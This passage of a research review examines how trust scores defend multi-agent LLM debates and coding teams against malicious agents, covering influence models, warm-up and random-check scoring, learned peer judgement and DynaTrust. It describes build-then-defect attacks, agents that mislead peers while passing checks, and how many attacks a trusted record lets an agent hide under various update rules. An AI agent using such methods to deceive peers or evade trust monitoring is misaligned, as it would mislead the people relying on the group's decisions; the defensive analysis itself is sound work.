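The formula changes when the agents form a star, in which one agent (the hub) talks to all the others (the leaves) and the leaves talk only to the hub. An attacker at the hub has a share of 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N, or 0.83 for six agents. Trust weights don't appear in this formula because each leaf gives all of its peer attention to the hub, its only peer. An attacker at a leaf has to persuade the hub first, and its share at equal weights is 0.40.

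### How well the model fits

Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation to debates among agents running on six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. The debates lasted ten rounds after the first answers and covered 100 everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 questions from ToolBench, which asked agents to pick the right software tool. R², the share of the variation in the agents' probabilities that the equation explains, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 depending on the model and test. When they fitted the equation to the answers up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, R² was still 0.766 to 0.968.

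These figures probably make the model look better than it is. Opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a prediction that nothing changes after round 7 would often do well too. The prompts also instruct a highly agreeable agent to shift its belief by 70–80% whenever a peer gives any reasoning, and a moderately agreeable one to shift by 30–40% if a peer exposes a real gap. Agents that follow these instructions will resemble a model in which opinions move by fixed proportions.

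Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used a harder test, scoring how well the equation predicts the changes between rounds. Three agents, each reading one other, diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 30–37% of the variation in the changes when fitted to the same debate, but only 4–12% when predicting a new run of the same case. Its fit was worst with Llama-3.1-70B, whose agents often became more confident in the right answer than any of them had been at the start. The equation can't produce this because it only takes averages. Adding a hidden belief that pulls on each agent throughout the debate raised the figure for new runs to 44% with Llama, but it didn't help with Qwen3-32B and made the predictions much worse with gpt-oss-20b.

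*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found that, on contested topics without a right answer, accounting for a similar pull towards the model's own view reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. If factual questions work the same way, an attacker that argues for an answer the model already leans towards will have more influence than the share formula predicts. A clone group would be especially vulnerable because all its members lean the same way.

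The trust weights are also harder to control than the equation suggests, because the agents effectively choose them as they read. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, found that agents' influence varies from question to question and depends mainly on how confident they are relative to the others. This helps a group whose confident agents tend to be right, but an attacker can always claim certainty. In one rule the paper considers, influence is proportional to exp(βC), where C is 1 for a fully certain agent and 0 for one that spreads its belief evenly. With β = 2, a fully certain attacker among five honest agents that each put 0.7 on one of five options would have 42% of the influence, compared with one-sixth if all six agents had equal influence.

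### Attack success by position

To test attacks, Abedini and colleagues gave one of six agents a random wrong answer and told it to defend the answer as its own view, never hedge, and argue harder when others disagreed. They used only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly by the end of the debate when no attacker was present. The attack success rate is the fraction of honest agents that start with the right answer on these questions and finish with a wrong one. Without an attacker, this fraction was between 0 and 0.14, depending on the model and test.

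The average attack success rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in fully connected groups, and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. The share formulas predict this order. Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally reduced attack success, but less so when the attacker was at the hub.

More agreeable agents have a higher ψ, so they should be easier to take over. This was true of all six models when the attacker was at the hub, but in the other two arrangements, more agreeable GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B agents were harder to take over. In one fully connected ToolBench setting, the attack succeeded against 28% of moderately agreeable GPT-5 mini agents but only 2% of highly agreeable ones. This is probably because the more agreeable agents sided with the majority, which was honest. An equation that gives each peer a fixed weight can't represent this influence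 of the majority, which Shu also observed.

In one of the published debates, a user wants to send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account. All five honest agents initially choose the right tool, SMS_v2. The attacker, at a leaf, argues for a tool called petFood, claiming that the obvious name is a decoy and that petFood is the messaging tool's real internal name. After one round, the hub gives petFood a probability of 0.8, even though the other four leaves disagree. All the honest leaves switch to petFood in the next round, and the group is still unanimous at the end. A weighted average could move the hub that far only if the attacker had about three quarters of the weight, nearly four times an equal share. A trust score in the prompt has to counteract arguments that persuasive.

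### Weights from test questions

The defence relies on a central system owner, who gives the agents questions with known answers and turns the results into trust scores. The scores are based only on the answer each agent gives before reading the others' answers, so an honest agent loses no trust if the others talk it into an error. Abedini and colleagues tested three versions.

The agents first answer ten test questions as a warm-up. Each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy on them, so 80% becomes 0.64. The score never changes afterwards. Squaring widens the gap between good and bad agents by a sensible amount. Agents with accuracies of 90% and 60% get scores in a ratio of 2.25, close to the ratio of 2 between the optimal weights that Ai and colleagues derived for five-option questions. But ten questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. An agent that is right 80% of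 the time will often get seven or nine right, for a score of 0.49 or 0.81 instead of 0.64.

**Random checks.** Every score starts at 0.5, and the owner checks a random 20% of the questions in the main run. For each check, let e be 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the current score. The owner updates a running average m of these errors and then the score W:

m ← 0.8m + 0.2e

W ← W + 0.4m, kept between 0 and 1.

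**Warm-up with random checks.** The scores start from the warm-up and then change with the checks.

In all three versions, each message arrives with its sender's trust score, from 0 to 1. The prompt tells the agents to rank their peers by score, add up the scores behind each option, and follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.

Agents don't necessarily make good use of a number in a prompt. *DebUnc* (2024) gave agents each other's confidence levels, and scaling a model's attention to each peer's words worked better than writing the levels in the prompt. Scaling attention requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't offer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) instead trains agents to use their peers' stated confidence. Abedini and colleagues rely on forceful wording, which can be used with any model.

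The table shows attack success with each version of the defence, averaged over both tests and all three arrangements of the agents. The attacker is very persuasive and stubborn, and the honest agents are moderately so. In the last two columns, the attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts to mislead.

| Model | No trust scores | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker honest at first | Warm-up with checks, attacker honest at first |
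|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Against an attacker that misleads from the start, the warm-up reduced attack success with every model, by about two thirds on average. Random checks helped with four of the five models but made results somewhat worse with MiniMax-M2.5. The checks take time to work because the attacker starts with the same score as every other agent.

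### Attackers that earn trust first

The frozen warm-up scores fail against a build-then-defect attack, whose average success rate rises to 0.73, more than three times the rate without a defence. GPT-OSS-120B, previously the hardest model to mislead, becomes the easiest.

The trust scores alone don't explain such a large rise. If each honest agent gets eight warm-up questions right and the attacker gets all ten, their scores are 0.64 and 1. In a fully connected group, each honest agent reads four honest peers with a combined score of 2.56, against the attacker's 1, so adding up the scores would still favour the right answer. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with ψ = 0.8, the attacker's share of the average opinion rises only from 0.54 to 0.61. The prompt also includes an instruction to let the highest-ranked peers dominate each agent's decision. This instruction probably causes most of the rise,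 because an attacker with a perfect warm-up ranks first. In a star network, a leaf that reads only a highly trusted attacker has no other peer to compare it with.

Continuing to check the agents after the warm-up brings average attack success back down to 0.22, the same as with no trust scores. Ministral and Qwen do better than without the scores, and the other three models do worse. Abedini and colleagues rightly see this as evidence that continued updates eventually detect the attacker, but a group that expects this attack gains nothing on average from the trust scores.

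The slow recovery follows from the update rule. If an attacker leaves the warm-up with a score of 1 and then fails every check, its score drops to 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.42, and reaches zero at the seventh check. With one question in five checked, the score takes about 20 questions to fall below 0.5 and 35 to reach zero. The attacker can also regain trust quickly. Five correct answers on checks raise its score from zero to above 0.5, so it could repeatedly rebuild trust and then exploit it.

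On these averages, the warm-up alone lowers attack success by 15 percentage points if the attacker misleads from the start and raises it by 51 points if the attacker waits. It therefore lowers attack success overall only if fewer than about 23% of attackers wait.

The attack in the second case doesn't require knowing which questions belong to the warm-up, because an attacker can answer all of the first 50 questions correctly. Abedini and colleagues call it a worst-case scenario because their attacker has that knowledge. The same approach should defeat random checks without a warm-up, since seven correct answers in a row on checks, or about 35 questions answered correctly, take an agent from 0.5 to a perfect score. Abedini and colleagues regard these checks as naturally robust because there is no warm-up to exploit, but they didn't test this attack.

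An attacker could also stay trusted without ever behaving well in a debate. Since the owner checks only the first answer, an attacker can start with the right one, pretend to change its mind, argue for a wrong one in the remaining rounds, and still pass every check. Checking final answers as well would expose the attacker, but would also penalize honest agents that it had misled. Ebrahimi's contribution scores address this problem by tracing who influenced whom, but they depend on a judge.

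### Cost to accuracy

Abedini and colleagues say that the defence works "without sacrificing cooperative performance", but they report only attack success rates for it. These rates exclude every question that the honest group would have answered wrongly, so they can't show whether the defence reduces cooperative performance. The more relevant comparison is the accuracy of an honest group with and without trust scores.

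A group whose agents all run on the same model can be expected to lose some accuracy, because the differences between their warm-up scores are mostly luck. Following whichever agent ranks first then reduces the group to one agent's accuracy, the same drawback that the halving rule has among equally good agents. Bause and colleagues prove more generally that shifting influence towards some agents improves on fixed weights only if the gain from relying on better agents exceeds the loss from having less diverse opinions. When agents have very different abilities, the gain from using trust scores could easily exceed that loss.

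### What the owner has to guarantee

All of this assumes that every participant trusts the owner who sets the scores, since the owner can give any agent control of the debate. That assumption is reasonable inside one company, but such trust is harder to arrange among agents from several companies.

The attacker must also be unable to recognise the test questions. In the experiments, the random checks came from the same set as the other questions, so nothing distinguished them. In real use, the owner would have to write questions that look like ordinary work and keep replacing them, because an attacker could learn to spot old ones or any taken from a public test. Even unrecognisable test questions don't help much against an attacker that targets only one kind of decision and answers everything else honestly. If it misleads the group on one question in a hundred, there is an 80% chance that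 nobody checks that question. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might target only decisions that the warm-up doesn't cover.

Agents aren't supposed to see their own trust scores, but they may learn them from other agents' messages, because the prompts tell honest agents to state their ranking of peers, including scores, as part of their reasoning. An attacker that reads those messages can learn how much trust it has and when to exploit it. It can also tell from a change in its score that a recent question was a test. Removing the instruction to state the ranking would prevent most of this, but the owner would then find it harder to see whether agents are using the scores.

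Tests with known answers add work without producing anything new, so if a fifth of all questions are tests, the group answers 25% more questions than it needs to. The owner can avoid most of that extra work by stopping each test after the first answers, before any debate. But then the tests could not catch an attacker that answers correctly at first and misleads the others during the debate.

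## Models trained to judge peers by their record

An agent wouldn't need trust scores from its owner if it could work out from its peers' past answers which of them to believe. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to do this. The model reads a record of earlier questions and its peers' answers, decides which peer is most reliable, and uses that judgement on a new question. The record doesn't mark the correct answers, so the model has to work those out too.

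Models are not good at judging peers by their record without training. An earlier benchmark, *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), varied how much reason a model had to trust its peers, and found that models struggled both to resist misinformation and to use their peers' answers to correct their own errors.

### Reading the record before the question

Zhou and colleagues first gave small models five past questions and a new one together, along with the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely, and rewarded only correct final answers. They then swapped the peers' roles on the new question, so a model that relied on the record should have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answer. But when Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' arguments, the swap lowered its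 accuracy on mathematics problems only from 86.5% to 81.1%. The model had learned to compare the current answers and mostly ignored the record.

Their remedy splits the task into two steps:

1. The model sees only the record and writes a short assessment of its peers.
2. The model sees that assessment, the new question and the peers' current answers, but no longer the record, and gives its own answer.

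In the explicit version of the method, the model ends the first step by naming the most trustworthy peer. It receives a reward of 1 if the name is right and 0 if it isn't. The researchers can check the name because they chose the reliable peer when they built the record. In the second step, the model receives a separate reward for a correct answer.

With only the peers' answers visible, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 73.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems after one-step training and 81.1% after two-step training with the naming reward. Adding the naming reward to one-step training lowered accuracy to 62.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers. Two-step training prevents this by hiding those answers during the first step.

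### Three persuasive peers against one reliable peer

The main experiments use four peers, five past questions and two harder tests. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with up to ten options per question, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options. In the adversarial setting, one peer is right on every question, past and present, and the other three are always wrong. The same model, Qwen3-30B, writes confident arguments for all four, so writing style doesn't reveal which peer is reliable.

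The table shows results when the model sees its peers' current answers without their arguments. The two small Qwen models were trained with reinforcement learning, and the larger models only followed the two-step prompt. "Record misleads" means that the peer with the perfect record is wrong on the current question and a previously unreliable peer is right.

| Test and model | Names the reliable peer | Accuracy alone | With peers, no record | With peers and record | Record misleads |
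|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| GPQA, Qwen 3-4B | 52.5% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 62.5% or 67.5% | 47.5% |
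| GPQA, Qwen 3-8B | 40.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| GPQA, DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| GPQA, GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% |

Zhou and colleagues report both figures for Qwen 3-4B on GPQA. The record helped in nine of the ten rows, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance because the test sets contain only 90 and 40 questions. One GPQA question changes the score by 2.5 points.

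Reinforcement learning mattered less than the two-step prompt for Qwen 3-4B, which scored 84.4% on MMLU-Pro before training and 82.2% after. Qwen 3-8B gained more from training, rising from 70.0% to 83.3% on MMLU-Pro and from 35.0% to 50.0% on GPQA. It still did slightly worse on GPQA when it had its peers and their record than when it worked alone.

Zhou and colleagues don't report a plain majority vote, but one would be easy to beat in this setting. Only one of the four peers gives the right answer, so at best that answer ties with three different wrong ones, and a random tie-break picks it 25% of the time. With the model's own vote added, the majority vote is at best about as accurate as the model alone.

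Recognizing the reliable peer is much harder on GPQA because the model has to judge past answers to questions that it often can't answer itself. The small Qwen models named the right peer 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A model that gets 55% of GPQA questions right could instead answer the five past questions itself and name the peer it agreed with most often. It would name the reliable peer about 75% of the time if its errors matched the three misleading peers equally often. Answering each past question separately might therefore work better than judging the whole record at once.

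### Learning reliability or copying one peer

The naming reward trains a narrower skill than estimating reliability. The model has to pick one peer, and in the adversarial setting that peer is always right. It never has to judge how much better one peer is than another, or whether any of them deserves trust. Five questions would rarely be enough for either judgement. Even with the correct answers marked, an agent with 60% accuracy would match or beat one with 90% accuracy on five questions about 21% of the time.

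In a second, more natural setting, Gemini 3 Flash was the strong peer and three much weaker models tried to answer correctly. With only the peers' answers visible, the record raised the accuracy of Qwen 3-4B on GPQA from 42.5% to 70.0%, but lowered that of Gemini 3 Pro from 90.0% to 85.0%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models gained little because the strong peer shared their knowledge, in which case trusting it would correct few of their mistakes.

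The models didn't always copy the answer of the peer they named as reliable. In the adversarial setting, a model that always copied would be right exactly as often as it named the reliable peer. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5-mini named the reliable peer 98.9% of the time but scored 87.8%, and Qwen 3-4B named it 96.7% of the time but scored 82.2%. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to copying, with 97.8% on both measures.

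This reliance lowered accuracy when the record was misleading. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, although it scored 90.0% alone. It also scored 35.0% when all four peers were wrong, so a correct answer from a peer with a bad record did not measurably help it. GPT-5-mini, which gained less from a reliable record, lost only about 10 points with a misleading one.

A model that never sees the record is unaffected when two peers swap roles, so its accuracy is a baseline for judging whether the record helps. On GPQA, seeing the record raises Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 10 points when the record is a good guide and lowers it by 52.5 points when it is misleading. The record therefore improves overall accuracy only if the trusted peer is wrong on fewer than about 16% of questions. On MMLU-Pro, the limit is about 43%.

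Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying too heavily on a peer that later fails or becomes compromised. As a partial remedy, they had the model first answer the question independently and included that reasoning in the second step. When all four peers were wrong, this raised accuracy on GPQA from 35.0% to 55.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45.0% to 65.0% for DeepSeek V3.2. Both models still scored well below their accuracy when answering alone.

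### A comparison with majority voting

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) compares a learned record with a majority vote, although its system receives feedback after each question on which answers were correct. A peer's weight starts from +1 for every past right answer and −1 for every wrong one. Past questions count more if they resemble the new one, and less as they get older.

With three peers, the weighted vote was correct about 60.9% of the time across six benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for the best single peer. This gain is small, but it is probably more typical of ordinary groups than the gains against three agents that are always wrong.

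Feng and colleagues also used the record to guide a central model's choice among the peers. This did the most harm while the pattern of reliability was changing, before the new evidence outweighed the old. When half of the record reflected the old pattern and half the new one, using the record made four of the five central models less accurate. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 68.9% to 66.0%. When 90% of the record reflected the new pattern, using it raised that model's accuracy from 71.0% to 77.0%.

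### The trust-agreement gap

An accurate estimate of trust helps a group only if its members act on it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) study this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using repeated negotiations. Five agents represent parties to a project, such as a company and an advocacy group. They negotiate five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each agent privately scores the options and has a minimum total score that it should accept. In each round, one agent proposes a deal and the others vote. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's. One agent's secret goal is for every negotiation to fail.

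The same agents play 20 games of up to 15 rounds. They carry no transcripts from one game to the next, only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compare three ways of updating it:

- **Beta reputation:** the agent counts each counterpart's good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and a program applies Jøsang and Ismail's rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
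- **Rubric:** the agent rates five kinds of behaviour, such as how often a counterpart's rejection was decisive in blocking a deal. The new score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the latest rating.
- **Free judgement:** the agent chooses its own criteria and uses the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights.

The main setting had one saboteur and four honest agents, two of them hard bargainers and two more flexible. By the fifth game, 82.5–100% of the agents' assessments scored the saboteur below every honest party. But showing agents these scores without explaining how to use them never significantly raised the rate of agreement.

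Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as

Δ = (highest agreement rate possible with the same model and trust scores) − (actual agreement rate),

where only the instructions for using the scores may change. Nobody can try every instruction, so they estimate a lower bound. They save the scores from games without guidance and replay them to agents that receive explicit advice on using trust in proposals and votes. The table gives the results for Grok-4.1-Fast in a second setting, with one hard bargainer and three flexible agents.

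| Trust update | Agreement, scores only | Agreement, same scores with guidance | Lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points |
| Free judgement | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points |

Part of this improvement comes from the guidance itself. With every trust score fixed at an uninformative 0.5, guided agents agreed in 49.0% of games, more than unguided agents with accurate scores. Accurate scores added another 12.5 to 17 percentage points. Agents with neither trust scores nor guidance agreed in 45.5% of games, so Beta scores without guidance may have reduced agreement.

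The gap also depends on the model and the group. In the main setting, Grok's estimated gaps were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash often judged trust more accurately than Grok, but guidance did not significantly change its agreement rate. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting, a deal acceptable to every honest party failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. These hard bargainers had usually identified the saboteur but rarely realised that its rejection made their own vote decisive.

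### How far negotiation resembles answering questions

Negotiators want different things, whereas honest agents answering a factual question all want the correct answer. A weighted vote can automatically reduce an untrustworthy agent's influence, but the saboteur in Sarker's games keeps a full vote however little the others trust it. If it rejects a deal, all four honest agents have to accept for the deal to pass. The size of the trust-agreement gap is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a debate would lose.

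The underlying problem does appear in question answering when agents must decide for themselves how to use a peer's answer. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each, and only two of the passages contained evidence for the answer. In each of three rounds, an agent chose whose answer to read and then revised its own. Giving agents a record from 40 earlier questions increased the share of choices that went to another agent with evidence by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. The agents' answer scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. When a Qwen agent with a record read an answer different from its own, it adopted that answer only about a quarter of the time, which limited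 how much choosing better peers could improve the result.

Newer models can be much better at turning evidence about a partner into a good decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which the model decides when to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. The scenarios specify all the probabilities and costs, so the best choice at each of three stages is known. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet often misjudged how much caution was needed. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet bought the performance contract after a success and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. It was right to buy more protection after a failure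 than after a success, but it bought too much both times.

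## DynaTrust and the agent that turns after earning trust

A malicious agent can mislead a group before it has any track record. In a test from *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents running on GPT-4.1 discussed news articles, and each held only part of the evidence. One agent received misinformation that GPT-5 had written from the article, along with an opposing stance to defend. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, and 37.4% of the other agents repeated it in their own conclusions. With the malicious agent present, 19.3% of the critical facts remained after three rounds of discussion, compared with 46.5% without it. GPT-4.1 had recognised every false claim when given the complete article, which none of the honest agents had during the discussion.

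A good record makes such an agent more dangerous, as Abedini and colleagues found with attackers that behaved well during the warm-up.

A trusted agent can also mislead a group unintentionally. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), three analyst agents assess a financial decision separately, exchange views over two rounds and pass the full record to a trader agent. Fabricated news worked about as well on this group as on a single agent (74%, a change of −1%), because the exchange produced an apparent consensus around the false story. Teams arranged as a star or a line were better at keeping the story out of the final decision, but it still appeared in some agent's intermediate output in every run. If one of the analysts had a long track record of good calls, trust weights would give the false story more influence, and the other agents could not detect the problem from that track record.

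*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides trust between agents into strength, scope and revocability, which is how fast the system can withdraw permissions. Revocability matters most when an agent earns trust and then turns malicious. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a defence against such agents in *DynaTrust*. They call them sleeper agents and assume that a specific trigger sets off the malicious behaviour.

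### How DynaTrust handles an instruction

DynaTrust protects teams of agents that write code together. Its vote decides whether to block an instruction that one agent sends to another, and not which of several answers is right. Every instruction goes through up to four steps:

1. A small local model, the fast auditor, screens the instruction. If the auditor is confident that it is harmless, it goes straight through.
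2. For anything doubtful or harmful, the system assembles a jury of agents whose roles fit the task and whose trust scores are high enough.
3. Each juror independently rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence, also from 0 to 1. A risk rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
4. The system divides the weight of the votes to block by the total weight of the jury, and uses the result to pass or block the instruction.

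Juror j's weight is its trust score times its stated confidence,

wⱼ = Tⱼ · Cⱼ.

A juror's stated confidence can easily outweigh its trust score when the two are multiplied. Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The first two state a confidence of 0.6, and the third states a confidence of 1. Their weights are 0.57, 0.54 and 0.60, so the least trusted juror has the most weight. If the trust scores were accuracies, the log-odds formula would give weights of 2.94, 2.20 and 0.41. The jury's vote is therefore closer to a majority vote among agents that have passed a trust check than to an optimally weighted vote.

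The audit then updates the sender's trust score with a variant of the Beta rule. For a count α of good evidence and a count β of bad evidence, the score is

T = α / (α + β).

A safe instruction adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω · Ψ to β. ω is at least 1 and is larger for critical tasks, such as generating code. The main change from the standard rule is the penalty factor Ψ, which makes an unsafe instruction count for more than a safe one. Li and colleagues specify only that Ψ is much greater than 1.

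When an agent's trust score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all its connections and replaces it with a fresh copy. The copy takes over the agent's role and connections but starts with a clean memory and trust score. This should work well if the attacker corrupted the agent's memory, for example through an instruction hidden in a document. If the trigger is in the model itself, the copy has it too, and the replacement only restores the compromised agent's trust score.

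### Attacks blocked and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust in four frameworks for teams of agents (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The agents were given five ordinary programming problems for every attack, in random order. The problems came from HumanEval, and the attacks were based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Some of the coding agents behaved normally until an attack triggered them, then sent harmful instructions or code to their teammates.

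On average, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of the attacks. That figure excludes the roughly 7% of attacks that the underlying model refused by itself. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7%.

A zero-tolerance version, which isolated an agent after one failed check, blocked slightly more attacks but disrupted the team's work. "False alarms" in the table are the share of ordinary tasks the system wrongly flagged as malicious.

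| Defence | Attacks blocked | False alarms | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Zero tolerance | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

For 500 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks, zero tolerance would block two or three more attacks than DynaTrust but would also raise about 65 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single attack can do. The extra false alarms clearly aren't worthwhile for a team that writes throwaway scripts, but they might be for a team with access to a payment system.

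Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. The results below are averages over the 20 combinations of framework and model.

| Version | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fast auditor only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except trust history | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 2.4% |

The averages for the full system differ slightly from the headline figures. Trust history raised the share of attacks blocked by 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by almost two thirds. A stricter threshold would normally block more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Trust history can improve both because it lets the system treat the same ambiguous instruction differently depending on who sent it.

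The larger jump, from 40.5% to 80.2%, is harder to explain. The fast auditor only decides which instructions the jury sees, and a jury that sees fewer instructions should not catch more attacks. Some other difference between the versions must account for the gain, but Li and colleagues do not identify it.

These results provide little evidence about agents that give wrong answers in a debate. A request taken from AdvBench is obviously harmful, so a juror can recognise it without knowing anything about the task. But a wrong answer to a hard question looks like an honest error, and a juror can recognise it only by knowing the right answer. GPT-4.1, for example, missed false news claims in discussion that it caught when given the full article.

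The tests also leave out most of the trust-building. The attacks were mixed in at random from the start, so an agent would typically have performed only a handful of good acts before its first attack, whereas a patient attacker could perform hundreds.

### An agent that stayed for 69 turns

In a longer case study, Li and colleagues followed one coding agent through a workload of 100 turns that included 20 attacks. Its trust score dropped sharply at attacks such as those on turns 7 and 34, and partly recovered while the agent behaved well in between. The score did not fall below the threshold until turn 69, when it reached 0.226 after the attacks had become more frequent. The system then replaced the agent with a copy, whose score was about 0.95 within its first three turns. When another attack came on turn 89, the copy blocked it.

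The system can block an instruction without isolating the agent that sent it, so the agent's attacks may not have succeeded during those 69 turns. But the agent stayed on the team, and each new attempt was another that the auditor and the jury could miss.

Li and colleagues present the delay as a strength because the system tolerates occasional lapses instead of removing an agent after a single one. Honest agents that sometimes produce a bad instruction need this tolerance, but it benefits agents that attack on purpose just as much.

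The last drop doesn't fit the published formula if every turn counts equally. One bad act could lower the score from at least 0.3 to 0.226 only if it supplied nearly a third of all the evidence against the agent, which is impossible after a long run of attacks. Perhaps the final attack came on a task with a high ω, or the program Li and colleagues ran differs from the formula. The calculations below use the published formula.

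### How many attacks a good record covers

Li and colleagues do not calculate how much misbehaviour a good record allows, but it follows from their formula. Take an agent with g good acts and b detected bad ones, all with ω = 1, and ignore whatever small counts it started with. The system isolates it when

g / (g + Ψb) < 0.3, which means b > 2.33 g/Ψ.

With an illustrative penalty factor of 10, an agent with 100 good acts can commit 23 bad ones in a row before the system isolates it at the 24th. With 1,000 good acts, it can commit 233. Without the extra penalty, an agent with only 100 good acts could commit 233 bad ones. The penalty factor therefore divides the number of bad acts an agent can commit before isolation, but that number still grows in proportion to its good acts.

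Detection is also imperfect. If each attack independently had a 92.4% chance of detection, about two would get through before the 24th detection. This estimate is probably too low for an attacker with a spotless record, because the 92.4% rate depends partly on trust history, which would favour the attacker.

An agent can also avoid isolation indefinitely by mixing good and bad acts. If a fraction d of its acts are bad, its score settles at (1 − d)/(1 − d + Ψd). For Ψ = 10, this stays above 0.3 as long as d is below about 19%, so an agent that begins with good behaviour and then commits one bad act for every five good ones is never isolated. The main experiment used exactly this ratio of attacks to ordinary problems. In the case study, attacks made up a fifth of the workload, just above the limit.

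Another update rule is a moving average that keeps 85% of the old score and takes 15% from the latest act, scored 1 if good and 0 if bad. The score falls from 1 to below 0.3 after eight bad acts, however long the good record was, but six good acts then bring it back above 0.7. Under the halving rule, two bad acts bring the score below 0.3. The table compares the rules for an agent that has behaved well 100 times, using an isolation threshold of 0.3 for each rule.

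| Update rule | Consecutive bad acts before the score falls below 0.3 | Share of bad acts an agent can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, no extra penalty | 233 | 70% |
| Beta, penalty factor 10 | 23 | 19% |
| Beta, penalty factor 10, forgetting factor 0.95 | 4 | 17% |
| Moving average, keeping 85% | 7 | about 60% |
| Halving, no recovery | 1 | 0% |

The moving average reacts quickly to a sudden change but is the second-worst rule against an agent that keeps alternating between good and bad acts. Under this rule, an agent that repeats a cycle of two good acts and three bad ones stays just above the threshold forever. Short memory limits how much trust an attacker can build up, but also how long a bad act counts against the attacker.

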